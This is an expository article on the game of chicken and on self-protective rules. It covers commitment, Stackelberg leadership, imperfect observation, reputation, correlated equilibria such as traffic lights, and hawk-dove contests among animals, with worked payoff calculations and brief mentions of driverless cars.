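# Commitment and predictability of self-protective rules in games of chicken and between autonomous systems

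## The game of chicken and rules for self-protection

Chicken is a conflict between two players in which each wants the other to give way, and the worst outcome for both occurs when neither does. The name comes from a contest between drivers, which the philosopher Bertrand Russell described in *Common sense and nuclear warfare* in 1959. Two fast cars start towards each other on a long straight road, each with the wheels of one side on the white line, and the driver who leaves the line first loses. Russell thought the governments of East and West were playing the same game with nuclear weapons. Biologists call contests of this kind between animals hawk-dove, and some authors prefer the name snowdrift. The two actions also have various names (dare and swerve, hawk and dove, go and stop), but each pair means standing firm or yielding.

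Someone who expects to face such conflicts often may adopt a fixed rule for self-protection instead of deciding each case separately. Examples are braking for anyone who steps into the road and never paying a blackmailer. Braking for everyone is a yielding rule, since it avoids the collision whatever the other side does. Refusing to pay is a firm rule, meaning that its owner resists pressure or punishes those who apply it. Both rules make their owner predictable to anyone who knows them. This predictability matters a great deal in chicken because each side's best move depends on what the other is about to do.

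### Payoffs and equilibria

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), a paper on agreements between players who can bind themselves, uses a version of chicken with the payoffs below. Each cell lists the payoff for the player who chooses the row, then the payoff for the player who chooses the column.

| | Stand firm | Yield |
|---|---|---|
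| **Stand firm** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Yield** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

The units are arbitrary, and the game is chicken because of the order of the payoffs: winning (5) beats mutual yielding (3), which beats losing (1), which beats the crash (−9). If losing were worse than the crash, the game would be the prisoner's dilemma, in which standing firm is better whatever the other player does, so knowing the other's choice in advance would not change a player's best reply. In chicken, the best reply is to yield if the other player will certainly stand firm and to stand firm if the other will certainly yield.

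A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. If both yield, each gets 3 but could get 5 by standing firm, and if both stand firm, each gets −9 but could get 1 by yielding, so neither pair is an equilibrium. When one stands firm and the other yields, the firm player would drop from 5 to 3 by yielding, and the yielding player would drop from 1 to −9 by standing firm. The game therefore has two equilibria in pure strategies (strategies without randomness), which differ only in which player stands firm.

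There is also an equilibrium in which both players leave the matter to chance. Suppose one of them stands firm with probability *p*. The other then expects:

- from standing firm, −9*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 14*p*
- from yielding, 1*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 2*p*

A player will randomise only if both options are worth the same, so 5 − 14*p* = 3 − 2*p*, which gives *p* = 1/6. The table is symmetrical, so each player stands firm one time in six. Each player's expected payoff is 3 − 2/6 = 8/3, or about 2.67. In 36 meetings, on average, they crash once (1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36), both yield 25 times, and one of them wins the other ten times.

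The payoffs alone don't determine which of these equilibria the players will reach. Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate the problem by asking whether the two should agree to a fair coin toss between the pure equilibria. The toss is worth 3 to each player. A player who expects the mixed equilibrium, worth 8/3, should accept, but one who expects to win outright, worth 5, should refuse. If both expect to win, no agreement can satisfy them both. Asking the players what they expect doesn't help, since each has a motive to claim that they will stand firm. A rule has force in chicken because, when the other side knows about it, it can determine which equilibrium the players reach.

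### The safest rule

A player who distrusts all such forecasts can compare the worst result of each strategy and choose the strategy whose worst result is best. Game theorists call the payoff this guarantees the security level, or maximin value. The worst result is −9 for standing firm and 1 for yielding. Mixing the two does not improve on yielding, because a player who stands firm with probability *q* expects only 1 − 10*q* against a firm opponent, so any chance of standing firm lowers the guarantee. The security level is therefore 1, and only a player who always yields secures it.

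The difficulty starts when the other side learns that a player will always yield. It can then get 3 by yielding or 5 by standing firm, so it will stand firm, and the yielder will get only the guaranteed minimum of 1. Game theorists call it exploitation when one player uses knowledge of another's rule to gain at the other's expense. Always yielding is the rule most open to exploitation, because no other rule gives an informed opponent as much as 5, the highest payoff in the table. A player who stood firm one time in ten would reduce the same opponent's expected payoff to 3.6, but the player's own expected payoff against a firm opponent would fall from 1 to 0.

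The yielder scores 5/3 of a point less than in the mixed equilibrium but eliminates the risk of a crash. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much one trusts the other side to be careful.

### Commitment

A player in a game of chicken should win if the other side knows they are determined to stand firm, just as a known habit of yielding makes them lose. The economist Thomas Schelling based his account of bargaining on this idea in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*. He argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Schelling later recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory rather than the book itself. A commitment, or precommitment, in this sense is a binding restriction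 on one's own later choices, made before the other side acts.

The usual illustration, which the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn used in the 1960s, is a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window. Collins, in *Strategic moves and commitment*, treats this as a two-stage game in which driver A first discards the wheel, and then the two play chicken as before, except that A has only one action left. With the payoffs above, driver B now gets −9 by going straight and 1 by yielding, so B yields. A gets 5, and does better with one option than with two.

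Schelling's own example is the sale of a house. The house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either take $16,000 or keep the house.

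The bet works only if it binds the buyer, and Schelling points out that it may not. The seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. The haggling would then continue with one more person. Collins notes that if a player can reverse a commitment, the game remains as if the commitment had never been made.

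The other side must also see the commitment in time to give way. A driver who throws away the steering wheel unseen takes on all of the risk and gains no advantage. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks, and plans to announce it a few days after switching it on, but the attack comes before the announcement. Schelling imagines bargainers who commit themselves by post, with each letter binding once signed. If two such letters cross, the writers may find that they have made incompatible commitments, and that honouring both would bring about the outcome both wanted to avoid.

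Even a commitment that the other side can see may fail if that side doesn't understand it or cannot act on it. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his later book *Arms and Influence*, compares some attempts at intimidation to threatening a puppy. If the animal cannot understand the threat, or cannot control itself, the threat fails. Schelling also borrows the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance". Before an accident there is often a period in which only one party can still prevent it, and the law holds that party responsible. A commitment leaves the opponent with the last clear chance, which helps only if the opponent is still able to back down. The Greek commander Xenophon placed his own men with their backs to an impassable ravine, but wanted the enemy to think it could retreat easily in every direction.

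### Rules that others read

A fixed rule can commit someone in the same way as throwing away the steering wheel, because it removes discretion. Schelling advised anyone who wants a threat to be believed to leave as little room as possible for judgment in carrying it out, since both sides will want to avoid the damage when the time comes and will look for a loophole. Some of his examples are ordinary rules. Trucks carried signs saying that the driver had no control over the alarm and lock. Yale did not let instructors change a grade once they had recorded it, which protected them from pressure by students. Such rules protect people by making pressure pointless, but only if the robber reads the sign and the student knows the regulation.

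A reputation for recklessness can make a threat credible without an automatic mechanism to carry it out. Kahn wrote of the "rationality of irrationality", the advantage a bargainer may gain when others expect irrational conduct. In the Hudson Institute's collection of his remarks, he gives the example of a reckless, heavily armed leader who tells the other side that one of them will have to be reasonable and that it will not be him. Kahn did not think a democracy with allies could act this way. Schelling had similar doubts about the American government, and wanted it to put itself in a position where it had to react as it had said it would. A reputation for madness is hard to maintain, especially for a government that must appear responsible in everything else.

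Yielding rules usually have a different origin. An engineer who makes a machine stop for every obstacle is trying to prevent collisions, and may not consider that people will learn this and act on it. Schelling observed that pedestrians cross busy streets against the lights and deter trucks by walking in front of them, and that Gandhi's followers could stop trains by lying on the tracks. In both cases the people in the way rely on the driver's unwillingness to kill them. People can rely even more on a driverless car that brakes for everyone.

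A rule chosen only for safety can work as a commitment even if nobody intended it to. If it binds its owner, and others know about it and have time to respond, it meets Schelling's conditions just as the discarded steering wheel does, but it commits its owner to the losing action. Other drivers can't see the motive behind the rule and don't need to. The motive matters when the owner chooses the rule. An owner who chooses it because others will know about it has to ask how they will respond, and may decide to advertise it, hide it or choose another, whereas one who thinks only of safety tends to learn the response afterwards.

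### Threats, promises and cheap talk

The distinctions between commitments, threats and promises matter for what follows, although everyday speech would call much of this threatening. A plain commitment is unconditional, so the driver without a steering wheel goes straight whatever happens. Threats and promises, as Collins defines them, are conditional, because they specify a response to each thing the other side might do. "If you stand firm, so will I" is a threat. If the other side stands firm anyway, carrying out the threat means taking −9 instead of 1, a loss of ten points for no gain. "If you yield, I will yield too" is a promise, and keeping it means taking 3 instead of 5.

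A threat or promise is worth little unless something makes the speaker carry it out. Collins describes a customer who threatens to complain about bad service. The customer gets −1 from complaining and 1 from letting it go, so the customer will let it go. The company can work this out in advance, and it provides bad service because that earns it 2, while good service earns it 1. The threat would work only if the customer had a device that forced them to complain. Such a device turns a threat or promise into a conditional commitment, a binding rule whose action depends on what the other side does or on the other side's own rule.

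Schelling describes a promise as a commitment to the other party in a bargain, who can release the promiser from it. A threat to go straight in a game of chicken works only if the opponent cannot cancel it, because an opponent who could release the driver from that commitment would do so at once.

Cheap talk is a statement that doesn't change the speaker's payoffs and commits the speaker to nothing. "I am going to stand firm" is cheap talk from a driver who can still steer. It may be true, since if the other driver believes it and yields, the speaker has every reason to stand firm. But a driver who intends to yield also wants the other to believe it and can say it just as easily, so the listener learns very little from hearing it.

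Others learn much more from a rule that they can observe and that its owner cannot drop at the last moment. Such a rule may lead to a payoff of 5 for its owner, or of 1. It may prevent a crash, or cause one if both sides have bound themselves to stand firm. For negotiators, collision-avoidance systems and driverless cars alike, the question is when predictability helps the one who follows the rule, the other side, both or neither.

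## Theory: what one side gains or loses when its rule is known

### Leader and follower

In 1934 the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described a market in which one firm sets its output first and a rival sees that output before setting its own. Game theorists now use his name for any game in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other, the follower, sees it and then chooses its best reply. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) gives the model two requirements, that the leader cannot backtrack and that the follower sees the commitment before moving. Schelling's bargainers had to meet the same requirements. To solve such a game, one works out the follower's best reply to each strategy the leader could adopt, then picks the strategy that leaves the leader best off.

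In chicken, as before, a leader bound to yield gets 1 and a leader bound to stand firm gets 5. These payoffs differ because the opponent knows the rule. If the opponent didn't know it and played the mixed equilibrium, standing firm one time in six, a player who always yields and a player who always stands firm would both average 8/3, or about 2.67.

### Committing to a probability

A leader can also bind itself to a random rule, for example with a machine that stands firm with probability *p* and yields otherwise. The calculation is the same as for the mixed equilibrium, so the follower yields when *p* exceeds 1/6. The leader's expected payoff is 3 + 2*p* if the follower yields and 1 − 10*p* if the follower stands firm.

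| Leader's chance of standing firm | Follower's best reply | Leader gets | Follower gets | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stand firm | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 1/10 | Stand firm | 0 | 3.6 | 1/10 |
| Just below 1/6 | Stand firm | −0.67 | 2.67 | 1/6 |
| Just above 1/6 | Yield | 3.33 | 2.67 | 0 |
| 1/2 | Yield | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | Yield | 5 | 1 | 0 |

While the leader's probability of holding firm is below 1/6, raising it only lowers the leader's payoff, but at 1/6 the payoff jumps by four points. Just above that threshold the follower always yields, so there are no crashes, even though the leader would have yielded in about five meetings out of six. A rule therefore doesn't have to be completely firm to be safe from exploitation.

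The leader at this threshold stands firm about as often as a player in the mixed equilibrium does, yet it gets 3.33 instead of 2.67. The extra two-thirds of a point comes from avoiding crashes. Two players in the mixed equilibrium crash once in 36 meetings on average. A crash gives them a combined −18, and any other outcome gives them a combined 6, so they lose 24 points every 36 meetings, or two-thirds of a point per meeting. The commitment removes this loss, and the leader gets the whole gain because the follower gets 2.67 either way.

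The follower must know the odds but not the result of the draw. Conitzer notes that committing to a mixed strategy differs from choosing at random which action to commit to, because in the second case the follower sees the chosen action before moving. In chicken, a follower who could see each draw would yield the one time in six that the leader drew "stand firm" and would stand firm the other five times, so the leader's average payoff would fall to 1.67.

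A leader who cares only about its own payoff still does best in chicken by committing to full firmness. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2018) prove in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* that if a leader's best commitment involves no randomness, then that commitment and the follower's reply form a Nash equilibrium of the original game, provided certain payoffs are not tied. In chicken, this is the equilibrium in which the leader wins. The milder rule suits an owner who wants to leave the other side with a higher payoff, or who isn't sure that the other side will notice the commitment.

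### When the follower may not see

Suppose the opponent yields if it sees the commitment, which happens with probability *s*, and otherwise stands firm. A player committed to standing firm then has an expected payoff of 5*s* − 9(1 − *s*) = 14*s* − 9. Yielding gives 1, so the commitment is worth making only if *s* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

This threshold depends on how the opponent behaves when it doesn't see the commitment. If it then stands firm only half the time, the threshold falls to 4/7. If it plays the mixed equilibrium, committing is better than yielding as long as there is any chance the commitment will be seen. A worse crash raises the threshold. With a crash payoff of −99 instead of −9, and an opponent that always stands firm when it doesn't see the commitment, the commitment must be visible at least 96% of the time.

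A mild rule needs much less visibility than a rule of always standing firm. Suppose the follower learns the leader's odds with probability *s*, and otherwise sees nothing and stands firm. A leader who stands firm just over one time in six then expects about 3.33*s* − 0.67(1 − *s*). This beats yielding once *s* exceeds 5/12, and it beats always standing firm until *s* reaches 5/6. At a 70% chance of being noticed, the leader averages about 2.13 with the mild rule, compared with 1 by yielding and 0.8 by always standing firm.

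These calculations assume that the follower trusts what it sees. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, considered a follower who sees the leader's move with a slight chance of error, and concluded that even a little noise eliminates the first mover's advantage. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, built a game on the same pattern, with the leader's choice in the rows and the follower's in the columns:

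| | S | C |
|---|---|---|
| **S** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **C** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower wants to match the leader. With perfect observation, the leader chooses S, the follower copies it, and the leader gets 4.80. Suppose instead that the follower sees a signal that is occasionally wrong. A follower who is certain that the leader chose S will dismiss a signal of C as an error and still play S. But if the signal doesn't affect what the follower does, the leader does better by switching to C, which gives it a higher payoff whatever the follower plays. A follower who anticipates this also plays C. Both sides playing C is the only equilibrium in which neither side randomizes, and it gives the leader 3.20.

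Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that the result depends on leaving out mixed strategies. When the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome. In Huck and Müller's version, with a 1% error rate, the leader plays S 99% of the time. A signal of C is then as likely to come from a real C as from an error, so the follower has reason to heed it and plays C after about half of such signals. The leader's average payoff is about 4.78, and it is still 4.60 with a 10% error rate.

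The reply seems to answer the objection, at least when errors are small. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that in almost all games, including those with many players, at least one outcome of the noiseless game survives in this approximate sense. Huck and Müller's laboratory subjects also moved towards the Stackelberg outcome with practice.

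Chicken differs from Bagwell's example because the leader's favourite outcome is already an equilibrium when both sides move at once. The leader can therefore still win when the follower observes its move imperfectly, but it is no longer guaranteed to. If the follower is sure that the leader will yield, it can attribute any sight of a discarded steering wheel to bad light and drive straight on. A leader who expects this has to yield. The follower could not reason this way if it observed the leader's move perfectly.

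*Rationalizability and Observability* (Penta and Zuazo-Garin, 2018) argues that in games of this kind the first mover may have the advantage even if nobody sees the move. Suppose driver B cannot see what driver A has done, but believes that A thinks B can. B then expects A to stand firm, and yields. If A expects this, A stands firm even knowing that B cannot see the move. The argument holds for any finite number of such layers, as long as somewhere in the drivers' beliefs about each other's beliefs it remains possible that B sees the move. The conclusion differs from Bagwell's mainly because the second mover in this model sees the move either perfectly or not at all, and so never has to doubt what it saw. Penta and Zuazo-Garin don't insist that people reason through so many layers.

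The follower may also have to give up some payoff to observe the leader's move. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a small loss of this kind leaves payoffs as they would be if the move were invisible, because a follower who is already certain of the move gains nothing by observing it. The value of commitment returns if players are less than fully rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds a mixed equilibrium that preserves this value in contests where the follower can give up some payoff for a signal and choose how precise it is.

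### Learning a rule from a few encounters

The other side cannot directly see the probabilities in a random commitment. The usual defence, given in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) for games between a guard and an attacker, is that the attacker can watch the guard many times and learn the odds before acting. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) studies what happens when the follower has only a limited number of observations. The follower in that paper knows that the leader has a fixed rule, estimates it from the observed frequencies, and plays the best reply to the estimate.

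A commitment that sits exactly on the follower's threshold does badly under these conditions. In one of their examples, the leader would get 1/2 from a follower who knew the odds exactly, but gets 0 from one who estimates them, however many observations the follower has. The same happens in chicken when a leader stands firm slightly more than one time in six and the follower has watched five encounters. There is a 40% chance that the leader yielded in all five, in which case the follower assumes the leader always yields and stands firm. This lowers the leader's average payoff from 3.33 to about 1.73. More observations don't solve the problem if the leader's margin above 1/6 stays tiny, because nearly half of all followers will still estimate a probability below 1/6.

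The leader can fix this by moving its rule away from the threshold. Muthukumar and Sahai show how to do this so that the leader's payoff approaches the full Stackelberg payoff as observations accumulate. In their simulations of random guard-and-attacker games with five targets, the adjusted rules did much better than the original ones, and the remaining shortfall shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations. They also proved that a leader has little to gain from misleading followers, because the most it could gain shrinks at a similar rate.

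In chicken, 13% of followers mistake a leader who stands firm one time in three for a yielder after five observations, and about 1% do after thirty. This safety margin lowers the follower's payoff from 2.67 to 2.33 when the follower reads the rule correctly, whereas in other games such a margin usually lowers the leader's payoff.

Muthukumar and Sahai note that rules without randomness don't have this problem, because every observation is the same. This helps an owner who always stands firm but hurts one who always yields, since a follower that already expects a fixed rule can learn it from a single encounter.

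### Reputation in place of a device

A player that cannot bind itself may still have a record of past play that opponents can see. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, analysed one long-lived player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and has seen all previous play. The opponents assign a positive probability, however small, to the long-lived player being committed to the action it would most like to bind itself to. *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (2020) defines the player's reputation as the probability opponents currently assign to this commitment. Levine and Fudenberg proved that the long-lived player's payoff across all Nash equilibria has a lower bound that approaches the Stackelberg payoff as the player becomes more patient.

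Suppose a player in repeated games of chicken meets opponents who start with a suspicion of one in a thousand that the player is a machine that always stands firm. An opponent stands firm only if it puts the chance that the player will do the same, whether as a machine or as a calculating player, at 1/6 or less. If the player does stand firm, the two crash, and Bayes' rule divides the suspicion by that chance, which multiplies it by at least six. The suspicion is therefore at least 6 in 1,000 after one crash, 36 in 1,000 after two, and 216 in 1,000 after three, which is more than 1/6. From then on every opponent yields. Meetings in which an opponent yields and the player stands firm never lower the suspicion, so a player who copies the machine suffers at most three crashes.

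A calculating player can always copy the machine, so in any equilibrium it gets at least as much as copying would give it. In the worst case, the player crashes three times and then wins every meeting. If it values each meeting at δ times the one before, its average payoff is at least 14δ³ − 9, which is 4.58 when δ is 0.99 and 1.21 when δ is 0.9. When δ is below about 0.894, this guarantee is less than the 1 that the player can secure by yielding, so the theorem doesn't help an impatient player.

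Without the suspicion, a patient player in repeated chicken could get any payoff from 1 to 5, depending on which equilibrium the players reached. *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* (2020) explains that Levine and Fudenberg saw their result as a way to choose among these equilibria. In chicken, as in several standard examples such as a firm deterring others from entering its market, the result leaves only those in which the patient player gets its highest equilibrium payoff.

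These assumptions exclude many cases. Each opponent plays only once, so it has no reason to build its own reputation for firmness. The player must also survive the early crashes, which a nuclear power or a driver on an open road may not. Finally, opponents must be able to learn from the record how the player would respond to a challenge. Levine and Fudenberg had to modify their result for games in which the players don't move simultaneously, because different strategies can then look the same to observers. If opponents move first and always give way, later opponents learn nothing about how the player responds to defiance.

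Opponents also don't usually see the whole record. In *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, Pei (2022) considers buyers who know only how often a seller took each action in the last few periods, and finds that the seller can secure its commitment payoff even if they see just one period. His proof requires that effort lower the seller's payoff whatever the buyer does. Chicken doesn't meet this condition, because a player who stands firm loses ten points against a firm opponent and gains two against a yielding one. Pei also cites another of his models, in which opponents see a recent stretch of the player's actions and at least one earlier opponent's action. In one equilibrium of that model, the patient player gets no more than the lowest payoff its opponents can force on it.

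A player can also build a reputation for keeping its word. In *A Reputation for Honesty* (2020), a patient player announces what it will do, and later opponents have some evidence of whether it kept earlier promises. If opponents are slightly unsure which actions are available to the player each time, the player can secure its expected Stackelberg payoff in every equilibrium, but if every action is always available, some equilibria give it a low payoff. An announcement that would be cheap talk in a single meeting can therefore become credible when the player has a record of keeping its promises.

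None of this helps a player that really is bound to yield. It cannot imitate the firm machine, and each time it yields, the next opponent who sees its record has more reason to stand firm.

### When leading beats following

In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) prove that a leader who can commit to any rule, including a random one, does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. They prove the same for any correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal such as a traffic light guides both players. Conitzer's intuition for the Nash case is that the leader can always commit to the strategy it would have played in its favourite equilibrium. The theorem applies to rules chosen with the follower's reply in mind, so it doesn't cover a rule designed only to prevent collisions.

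It also doesn't show whether a player should lead or follow. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who commits to rock loses to anyone who knows it. The best commitment is to choose at random, playing each option a third of the time, which neither helps nor hurts. The best random commitment also neither helps nor hurts in every other two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. In other games, leadership can benefit both sides equally. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two travellers claim compensation for identical lost luggage and the lower claim earns a bonus, so each wants to undercut the other and the only equilibrium is for both to make the lowest claim. Leonardos and Melolidakis find that a leader's best commitment there gives both players the same payoff, close to the best available to them.

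Chicken favours the leader because the follower's best reply to a leader who stands firm is to yield, which is what the leader wants. Yielding gives the follower its security level of 1, which is still better than a crash. If the crash payoff is −99, standing firm about one time in fifty is enough to make an informed follower yield, but a leader who always stands firm needs to be much surer that the follower has seen the commitment than if the crash were milder.

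The leader's commitment in chicken is also easier to keep than in some other games. Conitzer gives an example in which both players get 1 without commitment. The leader can get 2 by committing to its less attractive action, or up to 2.5 by committing to take that action just over half the time. But even after the follower has responded as hoped, the leader would gain by breaking the commitment. In chicken, a firm leader would lose two points by yielding once the follower has yielded. The leader is tempted to yield earlier, while the other driver has not yet yielded, because it would rather take 1 than −9.

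## Theory: how a shared public rule prevents collisions

A leader in chicken gains because the other side knows its rule and gives way. Drivers at a traffic light can also predict each other, but this helps them both because, under the rule they share, one stops while the other goes.

### Traffic lights and correlated equilibrium

Suppose the light shows green to one driver and red to the other, and each gets green half the time. Neither gains by disobeying, because a driver on green expects the other to yield and does best by going, while a driver on red expects the other to go and does best by yielding. With the payoffs used so far, each driver gets an average payoff of 3 and they never crash. In the mixed equilibrium, each averages 8/3 and they crash in one of every 36 meetings.

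The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974. Forges and Ray's 2024 review, *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, explains it with a mediator. The mediator draws a pair of actions, using odds that everyone knows, and privately recommends to each player their own action. The odds form a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying while the others obey. In most experiments, people follow such recommendations. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which one player's recommendation carries no information about the other's. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) points out that the traffic light is not a Nash equilibrium. If two drivers each tossed their own coin, both would enter the junction a quarter of the time.

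Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, wrote the conditions for obedience as inequalities. Let *c* be the chance that the mediator recommends standing firm to both drivers, *y* the chance that it recommends yielding to both, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ the chances that it recommends standing firm only to the first or only to the second. The first driver obeys if:

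- when told to stand firm, 2*w*₁ − 10*c* ≥ 0
- when told to yield, 10*w*₂ − 2*y* ≥ 0

The 2 is what a driver gains by standing firm against someone who yields (5 instead of 3), and the 10 is what a driver loses by crashing instead of yielding. For the second driver, *w*₁ and *w*₂ swap places. A fair light has *w*₁ = *w*₂ = 1/2 and no other outcomes, so it meets every condition strictly. In the mixed equilibrium both expressions equal zero, because each driver expects the same payoff from either action.

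Aumann's own example of chicken has different payoffs: 6 each if both drivers yield, 0 each if they crash, and, if only one yields, 2 for that driver and 7 for the other. A fair light gives each driver an average of only 4½ in that game, slightly less than the 4⅔ of the mixed equilibrium, because it never lets both yield. A mediator can raise the average to 5 by recommending each of the three crash-free outcomes a third of the time and telling each driver only their own part. A driver told to yield doesn't know whether the other has been told the same, so standing firm would bring 7 or 0 with equal chances, an average of 3½, while yielding averages 4. If the mediator announced both recommendations, a driver who expected the other to yield would stand firm. Keeping the recommendations private therefore helps both drivers in Aumann's game, but it can't raise the average in the table used here,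 where every crash-free outcome has a combined payoff of 6.

Players can reach a correlated equilibrium without a mediator. Aumann proved that they will play one if they start with the same probabilities about the world and it is common knowledge that each maximises its expected payoff given what it knows. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach, and it doesn't cover two drivers who each expect to win because they started with different beliefs.

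### Hawks, doves and owners

Animals settle many contests without serious injury. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked whether natural selection acting on individuals could explain this. They simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five strategies, including "Hawk", which always fought dangerously, and "Mouse", which retreated as soon as its opponent did. Against a Hawk, another Hawk averaged a payoff of −19.5 and a Mouse 19.5, so Mice could invade a population of Hawks. Against a Mouse, a Hawk averaged 80 and another Mouse 29, so Hawks could invade a population of Mice. Maynard Smith and Price were looking for an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that no rare alternative can invade once most of the population has adopted it. The alternative must do worse against the common strategy than the common strategy does against itself. If they tie, the common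 strategy must do better against the alternative than the alternative does against itself.

In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) reduced the problem to two actions, escalating (standing firm) and displaying (yielding). Winning adds *V* to an animal's payoff and injury subtracts *D*. Two animals that escalate get (*V* − *D*)/2 each on average, and two that display get *V*/2 each. If one escalates and the other displays, the first gets *V* and the second gets 0. If *V* is 4 and *D* is 24, adding one point to every payoff gives the table used here. When nothing distinguishes the two animals, the stable strategy is to escalate with probability *V*/*D*, which is again 1/6.

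That changes once the animals can tell which of them arrived first. Maynard Smith and Parker considered a rule, later called "bourgeois", under which the owner of a territory stands firm and the intruder yields. Suppose each animal is the owner in half of its contests, and owners are no stronger than intruders and have no more to gain. The table shows how a rare animal following a different rule would do in a population of bourgeois animals.

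| Rule | As owner | As intruder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bourgeois | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Always yield | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Stand firm one time in six | 3.33 | −0.67 | 1.33 |
| Always stand firm | 5 | −9 | −2 |
| Yield as owner, stand firm as intruder | 3 | −9 | −3 |

Every alternative does worse, so the bourgeois rule is stable. It can also invade a population that plays the mixed strategy. A bourgeois animal gets 8/3 against mixed-strategy players, the same as they get against each other, but it gets 3 when it meets another bourgeois animal.

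Ownership works here only as a label that both animals can see and only one has. Maynard Smith (1989), in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, compared it to tossing a coin. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, note that a rule that the animal facing the sun yields would work equally well. The reverse rule, that owners always give way to intruders, is also stable, as swapping the two labels in the table shows. Kokko and colleagues offer a reason why it seems not to occur in nature. In their model, a population in which everyone fights most probably evolves towards full or partial respect for owners.

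It is less certain that real animals treat ownership as an arbitrary cue. The best-known evidence that they do came from the speckled wood butterfly, whose males defend patches of sunlight, but Kemp and Wiklund, in *Residency effects in animal contests*, concluded that residency is not an arbitrary cue in that species. Owners may win because they are better fighters or have more to lose. The arithmetic in the table still holds for any two parties who can see who came first.

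### Conventions and focal points

People often find such a label without agreeing on one beforehand. Schelling discussed a couple who lose each other in a large shop and have to guess where to meet. Each looks for a place that stands out enough for the other to think of it too, which is called a focal point. On a narrow bridge, the fact that one car is already halfway across can also serve as a focal point.

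When a coordination problem recurs, its solution may become a convention. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis defined a convention as a regularity in behaviour that everyone follows, expects others to follow, and prefers to follow if the others do. The regularity must also solve a coordination problem that could have been solved another way, just as people who all drive on the left could instead have all driven on the right. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes Lewis's account as arguably still the standard one.

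Chicken doesn't fit Lewis's definition of a convention well. He required an outcome in which nobody would be better off if any one person, whether themselves or someone else, had acted differently. A driver who yields at a red light would get 3 instead of 1 if the driver on green had also yielded. Some later philosophers have therefore defined conventions as correlated equilibria, a definition that includes traffic lights and the rule of yielding to the car on one's right. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) treats both as solutions to chicken.

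A shared rule prevents collisions only if the two sides have different roles, each can tell which role it has, and each does better by obeying the rule than by disobeying it while the other obeys. Real rules can fail any one of these conditions.

### Deadlock between identical rules

Two players who follow the same fixed rule and have the same information will do the same thing, so either both yield or both stand firm. If the rule is to wait until the other has gone, they wait forever. Yielding to the right works for two cars on crossing roads because only one driver has the other on the right. When four cars arrive together from four directions, every driver has a car on the right, so all four wait.

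The payoff of 3 for mutual yielding assumes that someone soon goes first. Maynard Smith and Parker analysed a contest in which the two must instead wait each other out, which they called the war of attrition. In the stable population, animals give up at random moments and are prepared to lose *V* on average by waiting. The contest ends when either gives up, so each loses only *V*/2 on average. Each also wins *V* half the time, so the waiting cancels out the average gain. With the payoffs here, two drivers who both yielded and then waited each other out would average 1 each, the same as if they had lost.

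A tie-breaker based on any visible difference, such as who arrived first, avoids the waste. The rules for ships and aircraft use relative position. Chance also works if false starts do little harm. If each driver edges forward with probability one half, and both can stop in time when they move together, each attempt has a one-half chance of ending the deadlock, so ending it takes two attempts on average.

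### When the sides read their roles differently

The bourgeois rule leads to fights if both animals think they are the owner. Maynard Smith and Parker describe an experiment by Gilbert on swallowtail butterflies, whose males hold hilltops and normally drive strangers away quickly. Gilbert let two males occupy the same hilltop on alternate days and kept each in the dark in between. After two weeks he released both on the same day, and they fought a long and damaging contest. In *Escalated damselfly territorial contests are energetic wars of attrition*, Marden and Waage also report prolonged contests after they made both members of 13 pairs of neighbouring damselflies residents of one territory.

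These results fit the theory, but a male that has held a territory for days may also have more reason to fight for it. In *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)*, Krebs removed pairs of birds and later released them to face their replacements. The replacements were more likely to win the longer they had been there, a pattern that a rule based only on ownership would not produce.

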